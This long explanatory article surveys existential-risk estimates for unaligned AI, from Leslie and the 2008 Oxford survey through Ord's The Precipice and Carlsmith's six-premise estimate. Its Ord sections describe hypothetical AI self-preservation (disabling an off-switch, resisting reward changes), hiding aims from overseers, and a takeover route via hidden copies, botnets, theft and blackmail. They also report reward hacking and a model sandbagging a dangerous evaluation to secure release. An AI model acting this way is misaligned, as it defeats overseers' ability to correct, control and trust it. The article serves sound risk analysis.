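# Unaligned AI in surveys of existential risk: the arguments, the probabilities and the objections

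## What the surveys estimate, and the figures before 2020

In a survey of existential risk, a researcher or panel compares the dangers that might end humanity's prospects, usually by estimating the probability that each will do so within a century. These surveys regularly include asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and have included artificial intelligence since the 1990s. The best-known survey, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), ranks AI first, at about 1 in 10 over a hundred years. Other estimates range from far below 1% to more than 25%.

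That spread comes partly from real disagreement about AI and partly from differences in the questions. One author estimates the chance that everybody dies, another the chance that civilisation fails, and the periods range from decades to five centuries. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of ten, so it helps to define the terms first.

### Outcomes that count as existential

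Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the plainest form. The others are an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia, in both of which people survive. An existential risk is a risk of any of these. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential risks* (2002) applied the term to anything that might wipe humanity out or "destroy the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life". The two definitions differ slightly if read literally. If machines replaced people and flourished, humanity's potential would be destroyed, but that of Earth-originating intelligent life might not be.

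An outcome can be existential even if everyone survives. Governments and companies might hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide faster and usually better. After some decades, the systems would run the budgets, the courts and the armies, and steer towards aims that nobody chose. People would notice but have no way to take the decisions back. Daily life might even be comfortable, but humanity could no longer shape its own future. Ord calls this a "slow slide into an AI-controlled future", in a passage that MichaelA (2020) quotes and discusses in the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

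Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, it meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. Forecasters use "global catastrophe" for the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which at today's population is more than 800 million people. Such a catastrophe would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though each study sets its own threshold. AI is unaligned when its goals or behaviour differ from what its makers or humanity want. Makers and humanity can want different things, a problem MichaelA raises about Ord's estimate. For example, a system that faithfully serves a would-be dictator is aligned with its owner but with almost no one else. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or overrule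 the AI systems that shape the future. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of humanity's say over its future, with or without extinction. The slow slide described above ends in both loss of control and disempowerment.

### How to read the probabilities

A probability in these surveys is subjective, meaning that it expresses how strongly someone believes an event will happen. An insurer would use a measured frequency, but there is none for AI destroying civilisations. In a 2006 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom argued that people have to act on risk in this subjective sense, even if it later turns out that disaster was never possible.

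*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) describes a real case of that kind. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues checked the calculation and concluded that it would not. As far as anyone can tell, the objective risk was always zero, but it would have been reckless to assume so before the check.

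Many estimates are also conditional, meaning that they give the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. If someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does arrive, their overall probability of catastrophe from AGI is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. A newspaper could accurately report either the 20% or the 10% as that person's estimate.

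The time span matters as much. Pamlin and Armstrong point out that a risk of 1% a year amounts to a 63.4% chance of at least one occurrence over a century (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>).

The method used to summarise a group's answers as one figure can greatly change the result. Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 2%, while the mean, the sum divided by five, is 19.6%. The mean is so high because of the 90% answer, and the other four average only about 2%. Very low answers have much less effect. If the lowest answer were one in a billion, the median would stay the same and the mean would barely fall. A reader who sees only the median can therefore miss a worried minority, and one who sees only the mean can mistake that minority's view for the whole group's. In surveys of AI researchers, the mean is also higher than the median.

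### Why survival bounds natural risks only

Humanity's survival so far is better evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes than people's beliefs are. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) assumed that natural causes of extinction have a constant combined rate, μ per year, so that the chance of our species surviving *t* years is e<sup>−μt</sup>. They then worked out which values of μ are hard to reconcile with 200,000 years of survival, a conservative age for *Homo sapiens*.

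If the rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million; at 1 in 87,000, it would be about one in ten. They concluded that the true natural rate is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the second bound falls to 1 in 870,000. A rate of 1 in 87,000 a year is little more than 0.1% a century. Because the method doesn't depend on a list of hazards, the bound covers natural dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

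Humanity's long record may reflect survivorship bias. Only a species that has lasted long enough to do science can look back on its own record, so a long one might have been guaranteed and be no evidence of low risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if extinction rates were very high and reaching science were partly a matter of luck, the few species that reached it would mostly have done so early, before something killed them, and would look back on a short past. Our past is long, which suggests that extinction rates were not that high. In their simplest model of this effect, the correction loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two.

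The worry holds if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop, close to 200,000 years, with almost no chance of arriving sooner. They find that implausible because artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The bounds also fit the fossil record of other species. *Homo erectus*, for example, lasted more than 1.7 million years.

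This bound does not apply to new technology, because it holds only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen over the whole period. The same formula gives a much weaker bound when the record is short. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, which by the one-in-ten standard rules out only extinction rates above about 2.8% a year. At that rate, humanity would have roughly a 6% chance of surviving a century. For a kind of AI system that nobody has yet built, *t* is zero, so the formula does not rule out any extinction rate.

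The missing bound does not by itself show that the danger is large. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think man-made risks probably exceed natural ones, and cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in 1962 would have been more than four times their loosest upper bound on the annual risk from natural causes. But they concede that estimates of man-made risk are far more speculative, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is their own assumption. The survival argument also applies most directly to extinction, as MichaelA reports Ord acknowledging, and is less informative about unrecoverable collapse or dystopia.

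### Leslie, Bostrom and Rees

In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie published two estimates of the risk of human extinction over the next five centuries. His book *The End of the World* covered dangers from deadly diseases to high-energy physics experiments, and put humanity's chance of avoiding extinction at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". The quotation comes from *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education. The reviewer adds that Leslie chose not to combine the separate risks, so the remaining 30% is an overall judgement rather than a sum. In *The end is nigh*, a newspaper article published that February, Leslie put the risk at 40%. If the risk were spread evenly, 30% would be about 7% a century and 40% about 10%.

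Leslie was first inclined to say 5%, but moved to 40% after considering the "doomsday argument". As Leslie (1999) explains it in *Risking human extinction*, roughly a tenth of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. Our place in the whole human population is therefore fairly ordinary if humanity dies out soon, but if it lasts for ages and grows, we are among the very first, which would be a strange coincidence. According to the argument, we should therefore raise our probability of an early end.

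The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence. A 5% chance of early extinction means odds of 1 to 19. If a long future would contain 13 times as many people in total as a short one, a person is 13 times as likely to have any given place in the birth order if the future is short. The odds become 13 to 19, or about 40%. A future with a thousand times as many people would raise the same 5% to 98%, so Leslie's revision was comparatively small. Many philosophers would reject the whole argument. Mark Greenberg, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books (*Apocalypse not just now*), called it a case study in "probabilistic illusion" that depends on hidden assumptions. Anyone who agrees with Greenberg is left with Leslie's initial 5%, or about 1% a century. Leslie's 1999 list of dangers includes computers replacing humans entirely, but gives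 no separate probability for it.

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom named machine intelligence among the technologies that could cause an existential disaster. He thought it would be a mistake to put the probability of such a disaster, from all causes combined, below 25%. He gave no end date for this figure and presented it as a subjective opinion.

In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees put the odds that our present civilisation on Earth will survive to the end of this century at no better than fifty-fifty. Billions of people might outlive the failure of that civilisation, and their descendants might rebuild it, so a 50% chance of failure is compatible with a very small chance of extinction. Rees's judgement covers all threats together, without a separate figure for AI.

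### The 2008 Oxford survey

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives separate figures for AI, taken from an informal questionnaire at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guesses at the chance that various disasters would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction before 2100. For superintelligent AI, the medians were 10%, 5% and 5% respectively. AI and weapons made by molecular nanotechnology had the highest medians for extinction, at 5% each, followed by war of every kind at 4%, engineered pandemics at 2% and nuclear war at 1%. The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

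The last two numbers in the AI row are equal, which suggests that the participants expected AI to kill everyone if it killed a billion people. For nuclear war, dividing the last number by the one before it gives a one in ten chance that a war that killed a billion people would kill everyone. For a natural pandemic, the chance is one in a hundred. These ratios are rough, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

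Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, although some people may have left a box blank to mean zero, and in a small group this can change the median considerably. If seven people give a figure and four leave a blank that means zero, the true median is the second-lowest of the seven figures, but the published median is the fourth-lowest. They also warned of the availability heuristic, which makes vivid dangers seem likelier, and of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total when a danger is split into named parts.

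The report does not give the number of respondents, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the medians. Selection bias is a larger problem. People who attend a four-day conference on global catastrophes are likely to think such catastrophes more probable than their colleagues do, and the data cannot be used to correct for that. The survey is decent evidence that people already immersed in the subject ranked AI with the worst dangers in 2008, years before the current generation of AI systems. It is not evidence of what AI researchers or specialists in war and disease believed at the time, and the 5% figure is very weak evidence of the size of the risk itself.

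### Pamlin and Armstrong's twelve risks

Later work still used the 5% figure. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin, of the Global Challenges Foundation, and Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected the estimates they could find for twelve dangers, mostly over a hundred years. They used two levels of harm. An "infinite impact" is the end of all human life, or a collapse into great suffering from which civilisation never recovers, which is close to an existential catastrophe. An "infinite threshold" is a lesser harm that could start a chain of events leading to an infinite impact. For AI they gave 0–10% at both levels.

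They justified using the same range twice with an early, short version of the loss-of-control argument. In the report's executive summary (2015), they wrote that neither the groups that create extremely intelligent systems nor international regulators could easily control them. Such systems would probably try to increase their own intelligence and gather as many resources as possible, almost regardless of their initial goals. If those goals did not spell out the survival and value of humanity, the systems would build a world without humans. Extinction would then be more likely than any smaller disaster. They added that such a powerful intelligence could also deal with most of the other risks on the list.

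| Danger | 2008 survey: at least a billion dead by 2100 | 2008 survey: extinction by 2100 | 2015 report: infinite threshold, 100 years | 2015 report: infinite impact, 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 5% | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Nanotechnology (weapons only in 2008) | 10% | 5% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemic or synthetic biology | 10% | 2% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1% | 5% | 0.005% |
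| Pandemic (natural only in 2008) | 5% | 0.05% | 5% | 0.0001% |

Between the two lists, the worst-level estimate for every danger in the table except AI drops by a factor of 200 or more, even though an infinite impact covers more outcomes than extinction. The AI estimate stays where it was, and the endnotes explain much of this. Pamlin and Armstrong drew on specialist literature for nuclear war and pandemics, but for AI they cite two sources, the 2008 Oxford survey and a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel with its comments. The 0–10% range is therefore not an independent check on the earlier 5%, because it is partly based on that figure.

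Pamlin and Armstrong themselves called AI the risk about which least is known, and wrote that the only existing estimates came from a small group, many of them with "a passion for AI". Their chart shows an AI figure drawn from a conference questionnaire and a comment thread alongside a 0.00013% chance of an infinite impact from an asteroid, which is based on crater records and tracked orbits. AI's first place in that ranking may well have been right, but the evidence for it was of a different and much weaker kind than the evidence for the asteroid's low ranking.

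Little changed over the next five years. When MichaelA looked in 2020 for something equally comprehensive to compare with Ord's new table, the closest match available was the twelve-year-old Oxford survey.

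## The Precipice: Ord's argument and his one-in-ten estimate

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose first degree was in computer science, argued in thirteen pages of *The Precipice* that a sufficiently capable AI system could take control of the future away from humanity. His 1 in 10 estimate appears in a separate table, and he did not present it as proved by the argument. In a podcast interview the month the book was published, he said a reader can follow what he writes about a risk without feeling compelled to accept his number (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*). He gave numbers anyway because a "serious" risk might mean one in a million or something far higher, and he thought readers would want to know which he meant.

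### From intelligence to loss of control

Ord begins by observing that humans decide what happens to other animals, such as chimpanzees and blackbirds. In Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), a shortened magazine version of the chapter, he attributes this control to our mental abilities. If researchers built a system that surpassed people in almost every domain, humanity would lose that advantage and, without a good plan, should expect to lose control too.

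Talking to Wiblin and colleagues, Ord counted communication, learning and teamwork, both within and between generations, as mental abilities, along with individual cleverness. This broad definition makes the premise easier to accept, since the cleverest people don't generally run the world. It also means AI would need more abilities to match humans. A system that solved hard problems but couldn't build up knowledge or cooperate would lack part of what gave humans their position, though many copies of a system would have that part if they shared what they learned.

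The argument also needs AGI to be a real prospect this century. Ord's main evidence is a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine-learning researchers. On average, they gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, and a 10% chance that it would do so by 2025. *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, a forum post that reproduces the chapter in full, includes Ord's warning that the survey measures what experts find plausible, and that they disagreed a great deal. He also describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess in 2017 and went from novice to grandmaster level in four hours. The same algorithm surpassed every human at Go within eight hours, and Ord considers this generality more important than its success at chess.

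The hard part is giving such a system the right goals. The leading approach when Ord wrote was reinforcement learning, in which developers let a system act, score the results with a rule called the reward function, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In a video game, developers can use the points on the screen as the score. For a drone, they can let the system watch an expert pilot and infer a rule, such as a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. Ord thinks neither method comes close to working for human values, because nobody can write them all down and no system could yet infer them in full from watching people, who also disagree with one another and change their minds.

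Even a simple reward function can fail to capture what its designers want. In an interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord recalled a system playing an old Atari game in which crossing the edge of the screen brought up a new map. The system hopped back and forth across the edge until a prize appeared nearby, grabbed it and went back to hopping. It scored more points per minute this way than by playing the game as intended. This is harmless in a game, but Ord expects the gap between what people reward and what they want to matter more as systems gain more power to change the world. The problem arises even when developers mean well, and some will instead be trying to win wars or maximise profits.

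Ord then argues that a capable system would adopt the same few instrumental goals whatever its final goal was. An instrumental goal is worth pursuing because it helps to achieve something else. Suppose a system earns one point for each day it works and plans a thousand days ahead, and its operators intend to switch it off tonight. If it lets them, it earns nothing more. If it can disable the switch by giving up a day's work, it loses one point but could still earn hundreds. It would have the same reason to disable the switch whatever the points were for, even if it didn't fear death.

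The system would have the same reason to stop anyone from changing its reward function, because the altered system would no longer pursue what the current function rewards. It would also have reason to gather money, computers and helpers, which are useful for nearly any purpose. Since people would try to interfere, it would have reason to hide these aims until they could no longer stop it. Control over humanity's future would secure all of these aims at once, so Ord expects a sufficiently intelligent system to seek it.

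My thousand-day example would be misleading without its planning horizon.

A system that counts only today's reward gains nothing by disabling the switch, so the conclusion applies to systems that plan over long periods and choose actions for their consequences. Ord accepted this limit when he told Wiblin and colleagues that a machine that only answered questions would worry him far less, because it would hardly resemble a rival species. But if developers reward the machine for answers that people rate as accurate, it chooses its words for their effect on the raters, and Ord thinks many of the same problems return.

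Ord argues that a machine capable of taking over the world would notice that people didn't want it to, and would therefore have a reason for secrecy. He is replying to some sceptics' objection that the scenario requires such a machine to be too stupid to notice this. The unsolved problem is how to build a system that, on finding that its goals conflict with what people want, changes those goals rather than its tactics.

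### A route to power

Ord argues that an AI system could take over without robots. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan conquered by using words to get other people to act for them, and a computer can also produce words. In his illustration, a system first hides thousands of copies of itself on poorly secured computers, so that deleting the original would not stop it. It hijacks millions more machines to form a botnet, a network of computers under one hidden controller, and steals from the bank accounts it finds there. With the money, and with blackmail or propaganda, it recruits human helpers. By then it has about as much power as a rich criminal organisation and is much harder to get rid of.

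Human criminals have done each of these things over the internet, which is good evidence that the early stages are possible. Ord calls the last stage, the rise to world power, more speculative. The system might run millions of cooperating copies, improve its own intelligence, invent new weapons, manipulate national leaders or have its followers use weapons of mass destruction. Only one of these has to work. But the separate crimes don't show that the whole sequence is possible, and no hacker has turned a botnet into a rival to a major state. The dictators' rise was closer in scale, although they had armies and parties full of people who shared some of their aims.

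Ord offers this route as a lower bound because a more intelligent system could find better ones that people can't foresee. That is fair reasoning about the attacker, but it doesn't show how well defenders would do with warning and AI systems of their own. James Fodor, whose critique of the book is covered in a later section, thinks Ord rates the danger too high.

One objection to Ord's argument is that researchers might decline to build the system if the danger is so clear. Ord takes this seriously, and notes that the objection gets stronger as more researchers admit the danger. He answers that developers will disagree about the risk, and those who think it is small will go ahead. Suppose twenty groups could each build the system, and each has an independent 5% chance of badly underestimating the danger. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%.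 Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Incentives make it worse, because a developer who expects most of the benefits may accept a 10% risk that falls on everyone. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that nuclear weapons are a warning, because their capacity for mutual destruction was obvious and some planners counted it as an advantage.

### Control lost, people still alive

Ord's argument does not require everyone to die. "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk," he said in the same interview. He doubts that even a badly misaligned system would want to kill everyone, since humans might be the most interesting thing within its reach. People could survive as objects of study or as tools in a future that served the system's goals, which Ord still counts as an existential catastrophe.

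In the full chapter, Ord also writes that if an AI system took over, the future would depend on how a small number of people had set it up, and with luck the result might be decent. His 10% is therefore the chance of losing control in a way that turns out badly.

Ord's estimate includes catastrophes that leave survivors, but from the start people have misreported it as an estimate of extinction alone. The episode notes that Wiblin and colleagues published with their interview describe it as the chance of unaligned AI "causing human extinction in the next century". The same mistake makes earlier figures look more comparable to Ord's than they are. The 5% from the 2008 Oxford questionnaire was for extinction before 2100, so someone who agreed with it could also agree with Ord's 10% if they thought half of the catastrophes would leave survivors.

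Ord also differs from most forecasters in dating a catastrophe to the point of no return, when humanity can no longer save its potential, even if the visible harm comes later. For an asteroid, that would be the last day on which a deflection mission or a food stockpile could have helped. A slow AI takeover that became irreversible in 2110 would count towards the hundred years his estimate covers, even if nobody suffered from it until 2150.

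### The table and its total

Ord's table covers the hundred years after the book. He puts the natural risks at 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcano, 1 in a million for an asteroid or comet and 1 in a billion for a stellar explosion. He gives 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, 1 in 10,000 to naturally arising pandemics and 1 in 30 to engineered ones. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* also records two catch-all entries, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and dystopian scenarios. Ord gives unaligned AI 1 in 10 and puts the total risk at 1 in 6.

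The human-made entries, with natural pandemics among them as in Ord's own grouping, add up to about 19%, which is closer to 1 in 5. But adding them double-counts the futures in which more than one of the disasters would have struck. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of escaping them all is the product of its chances of escaping each:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.9999 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.9 ≈ 0.82

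That leaves a risk of about 18%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. Ord had already rounded the separate entries, so closer agreement would be a coincidence. The risks probably aren't fully independent either. A society that is reckless with AI may well be reckless with pathogens too, and if the dangers tend to occur together, the total risk is a little lower.

Without AI, the same calculation gives a total of about 9%. AI therefore contributes more to Ord's total than all the other risks combined, and anyone who rejects his AI estimate should be much less alarmed by his total of 1 in 6.

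The 1 in 6 is also lower than the risk of about 1 in 3 that Ord would expect if people carried on as they were. He compared the higher risk to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and thought humanity would probably remove one. He expected near misses and growing evidence to make people take the risks more seriously, especially those from AI and engineered pandemics. His figures therefore already include a good deal of future safety work, so a sceptic who says that society will react to the danger can disagree with him only about how much the reaction will help.

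### A half times a fifth

Ord explained the AI figure to Wiblin and colleagues as the product of two probabilities. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century. If they did, he gave humanity an 80% chance of staying in charge of its future through the transition, which leaves a 20% chance of failure and an overall risk of about 10%.

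He based the 50% on his knowledge of the field and on surveys, saying that typical AI experts and the public both gave estimates near that number. But the survey in his own book, read literally, supports a higher figure. Researchers who give a 50% chance by 2061 must give at least 50% by 2120, and presumably a good deal more, since they are unlikely to expect progress to stop in 2061.

The 20% has less support. Ord's main reason is that the people trying to align AI find the problem extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. But in the 2016 survey, half of the respondents put the chance that the long-term effect of AGI would be "extremely bad" at 5% or more, so the median was near 5%, a quarter of Ord's figure. Multiplied by Ord's 50% chance of AGI, 5% would give an overall risk of 2.5%.

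So Ord relies on typical AI researchers for whether AGI will arrive, and on a smaller group, alignment researchers, for whether it will go badly. Alignment researchers have studied the problem most closely, which is a reason to rely on them, but they usually chose to work on it because it already worried them. The same selection effect weakened the Oxford questionnaire. The surveys don't show which group is right, and the choice between them changes the estimate by a factor of four.

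Ord thought such gaps mattered less than they seem to. He told Wiblin and colleagues that 2% was "just not all that different" from his own estimate. In such an uncertain area, he said, it takes little evidence to shift someone by a factor of five, and the right response to a 2% risk would be much the same. That is plausible for deciding whether governments should fund safety research, but harder to defend for measures that give up large benefits, such as halting a technology, where a fivefold difference in risk could easily reverse the decision.

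Newer forecasts can replace either number. A 2026 expert panel, which a later section covers, gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100. If Ord's 20% stays fixed, the risk becomes 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and the total for all the dangers in the table rises from 18% to about 23%. But the two forecasts use different definitions and periods. Ord's condition is a system more intelligent than humanity, and his period runs to about 2120. If the panel set a lower bar for AGI, some of its 80% covers systems that could not take control of anything, and the 20% would be too high for those. The 20% could also depend on when AGI arrives, because an early arrival leaves less time for safety research.

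### How uncertain the figure is

Ord writes in the table's caption that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that means a range of about 3% to 30%. If only the AI estimate changes, the total for all risks ranges from about 12% to 36%.

The factor of 3 is closely related to the rounding. A commenter on Michael Aird's post about the estimates noted that many are powers of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between one power of ten and the next is √10, or about 3.2, times the lower one, so an estimate that is off by more than that factor should have been rounded to a different power. Saying that an estimate has the right order of magnitude is therefore nearly the same as saying it is right to within a factor of 3.

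Aird found even that surprisingly confident. Researchers have at least some relevant data and established models for asteroids, but he thought it reasonable to be unsure of the order of magnitude of the risk from AI, even after years of study. He also noticed that the true risk could be a hundredth of a 10% estimate but not a hundred times it. The optimizer's curse, which a later section covers, is the tendency for the highest of several uncertain estimates to be too high, and it also suggests that the true risk may be lower.

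Ord describes his 10% as an average. Someone far better informed than anyone alive would assign AI some particular chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord doesn't know what that chance would be, so he spreads his belief over a wide range and takes the mean. Someone who thinks the better-informed answer is equally likely to be 1% or 19% would also report 10%, even though they would be sure that the answer isn't 10%. This is why he expects the largest and most uncertain figures in the table to change most as evidence comes in.

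### Where to start

With so little evidence, an estimate depends heavily on the starting probability. Koehler put the usual objection to Ord, that under deep uncertainty one should start with a low probability and raise it only on strong evidence. Ord thinks this rule suits scientific debate, where putting the burden of proof on whoever makes a surprising claim limits false positives, but he doesn't think it is a way to work out what is true. If researchers consider it about as likely as not that AI will overtake humans, he sees no reason to start near zero for what might follow. He would start somewhere between 5% and 95% for the chance that humans are no longer in control.

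Bayes' rule shows how much the starting estimate matters. Suppose two people agree that the arguments for danger are ten times as likely to look this convincing if the danger is real as if it is not. The one who starts at 0.1% ends at about 1%, and the one who starts at 5%, the bottom of Ord's range, ends at about 34%. Their final estimates still differ by a factor of more than thirty. Ord concedes that in cases like this the evidence is too limited to bring everyone to the same estimate.

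Ord illustrates the disagreement with an exchange between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about whether an atomic bomb was possible. Fermi thought being conservative meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the bomb would work and taking precautions. Ord saw the same split at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Everyone agreed to use conservative assumptions about progress, but half meant assuming slow progress and half meant assuming the danger would come early. Szilard was right about the bomb, but one case chosen because it came true can't show which approach works better in general.

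Koehler made a better objection, that if ignorance about a technology is a reason for concern, people should worry most about the things they have never thought of, and there is no end to those. Ord agreed that ignorance alone is not enough. He said he would be much less concerned about AI without the comparison to humanity's rise and the argument about instrumental goals. His high starting point therefore depends on the reasoning in the chapter, and anyone who finds that reasoning weak need not start at 5%.

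A commenter on Aird's post gave another reason to start lower. Most kinds of disaster are more often small than large, so if some danger had a 3% chance of killing everyone, people should already have seen versions of it that killed one person in ten. Another commenter replied that AI may have no common small version, because a system with the means and the motive to kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill the rest. Aird thought that was true of some AI scenarios but not others. His stronger point was that the worrying technologies are new or don't exist yet, so the absence of small disasters so far is little evidence that the risk is low.

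### What the one in ten includes

The table has one line for AI, "unaligned artificial intelligence", and Aird could not tell how much Ord meant it to cover. The chapter mostly describes a system that pursues its own goals and seizes power. Ord then mentions other threats, including the gradual handover of decisions to AI systems and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones, without saying whether his 1 in 10 estimate includes them.

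Aird drew up a longer list of ways AI could lead to catastrophe. A system might try to follow its operators' instructions and make a catastrophic mistake. It might faithfully serve a malicious operator. It might give people what they think they value, when on reflection they would have wanted something else. A system with no goals of its own could also make nuclear war more likely, for example by upsetting the balance between the nuclear powers. Aird tentatively thought that none of the main routes was more important than the others combined.

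If the 1 in 10 covers all of these routes, it is Ord's total estimate for AI. If it covers only the seizure of power and the other routes carry a substantial risk, his total estimate must be higher than 10%. He may also have thought the other routes negligible, but Aird doubted this because the table includes a risk as small as one in a billion.

The interview with Wiblin and colleagues, from the month before Aird's post, supports the broad reading. Ord's second question there is whether humanity will still be in charge of its future after superior machines arrive. A gradual handover would count as failure, as would a sudden coup. Misuse is harder to classify. A permanent dictatorship that relied on obedient AI would leave humanity without a say, but it could equally belong with the dystopian scenarios under the 1 in 50 estimate. Ord's figure may therefore cover more scenarios than an estimate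 limited to power-seeking AI, so the two may not be directly comparable.

### What Ord has said since 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reassessed his four biggest risks. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. For AI, he found large changes, some raising the risk and others lowering it.

The main technical change was the shift from game-playing agents to language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of human text. A language model is not inherently an agent, so the scenario in the book no longer applied directly. Its training text also includes many examples of people judging one another's behaviour. In 2020 Ord had worried that nobody could convey human values to a machine in enough detail. By 2024 he thought the machines had plenty of information about ethics, and the remaining challenge was to make them care about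 it. That removes the first difficulty from his argument but not the second, since the chapter had already assumed that a dangerous system would understand what people want.

Competition had become worse in 2023, when Microsoft used a chatbot to challenge Google's search business and the race between specialist AI companies turned into one between some of the largest firms in the world. The chatbot threatened revenge on a journalist who had written about it negatively. Ord thought it was only simulating a character who would seek revenge, but he feared that commercial pressure would lead to riskier releases and make it harder for a company to stop.

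He was more encouraged by governments. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the US and the UK had each founded an AI safety institute. Ord called the overall picture mixed and did not publish new numbers. His earlier estimates were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none had moved far. Rounding that coarse could hide a considerable change, since a risk that rose from 7% to 20% would still round to 1 in 10.

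Language models had become somewhat less reassuring by November 2025. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord explained that developers were now adding reinforcement learning to text prediction to make the models better at programming and mathematics, which was making them more like agents again. He described models that reasoned about how their examiners would mark them, and programs that passed the known tests and did nothing else. In one experiment, a model deliberately did badly on a dangerous skill after learning that high scores would prevent its release. *The Precipice* had called AI the most speculative of its major risks, but Ord now said the case was "certainly less speculative". He added that capable people in the field still thought the danger overblown, and that progress might stall or alignment might prove easy.

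Ord's most detailed recent statement is an interview with Wiblin, recorded on July 2, 2026, whose transcript 80,000 Hours published as *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. Much of it concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Ord considered a runaway intelligence explosion unlikely but credible. Fifteen years earlier, he and others had imagined that a program might rewrite itself a thousand times in a day with no one able to intervene. He said the gradual process now under way looks somewhat safer because people have time to watch, test and correct.

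He still saw several ways it could raise the risk. Faster research would probably improve AI's capabilities more than the means of controlling it. A misaligned model could pass its own goals on to the models it helped to build. Society might skip the intermediate systems, whose smaller failures it could have learned from, and the leading developer might pull so far ahead that power became concentrated in a few hands. Ord favoured a moratorium on superintelligence until society found a compelling case for lifting it.

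He also told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He defined it as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least doubled the pace of scientific progress. He stressed how uncertain the date was and did not rule out an arrival within nine months. But a 50% chance by 2038 leaves more than eighty years of the century his 2020 estimate covered, so he can hardly still put the chance of arrival in that century at 50%. If that chance is now 90%, and the chance of losing control once such systems exist is still 20%, the total risk would be 18%. For the total to stay at 10%, the chance of losing control would have to fall to about 11%.

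## Carlsmith's estimate, premise by premise

Ord reached 10% by multiplying two probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, multiplied six, one for each premise of his argument, to get a risk of about 5% by 2070.

The estimate is narrower than Ord's. It covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, so it leaves out deliberate misuse. It also stops at 2070, about fifty years earlier than Ord's. Carlsmith picked that date so that many readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

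### The six premises

Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true.

1. By 2070, people can afford to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as research, hacking or persuasion), make plans, and understand what power would do for those plans: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that look good enough to deploy: 40%.
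4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5.1%.

Carlsmith doesn't argue in the report for his 65% forecast for feasibility, and he invites readers to substitute their own number. Replacing it with 100% gives 7.9%, his implied estimate of the risk if such systems become feasible by 2070. Ord's nearest equivalent is 20%.

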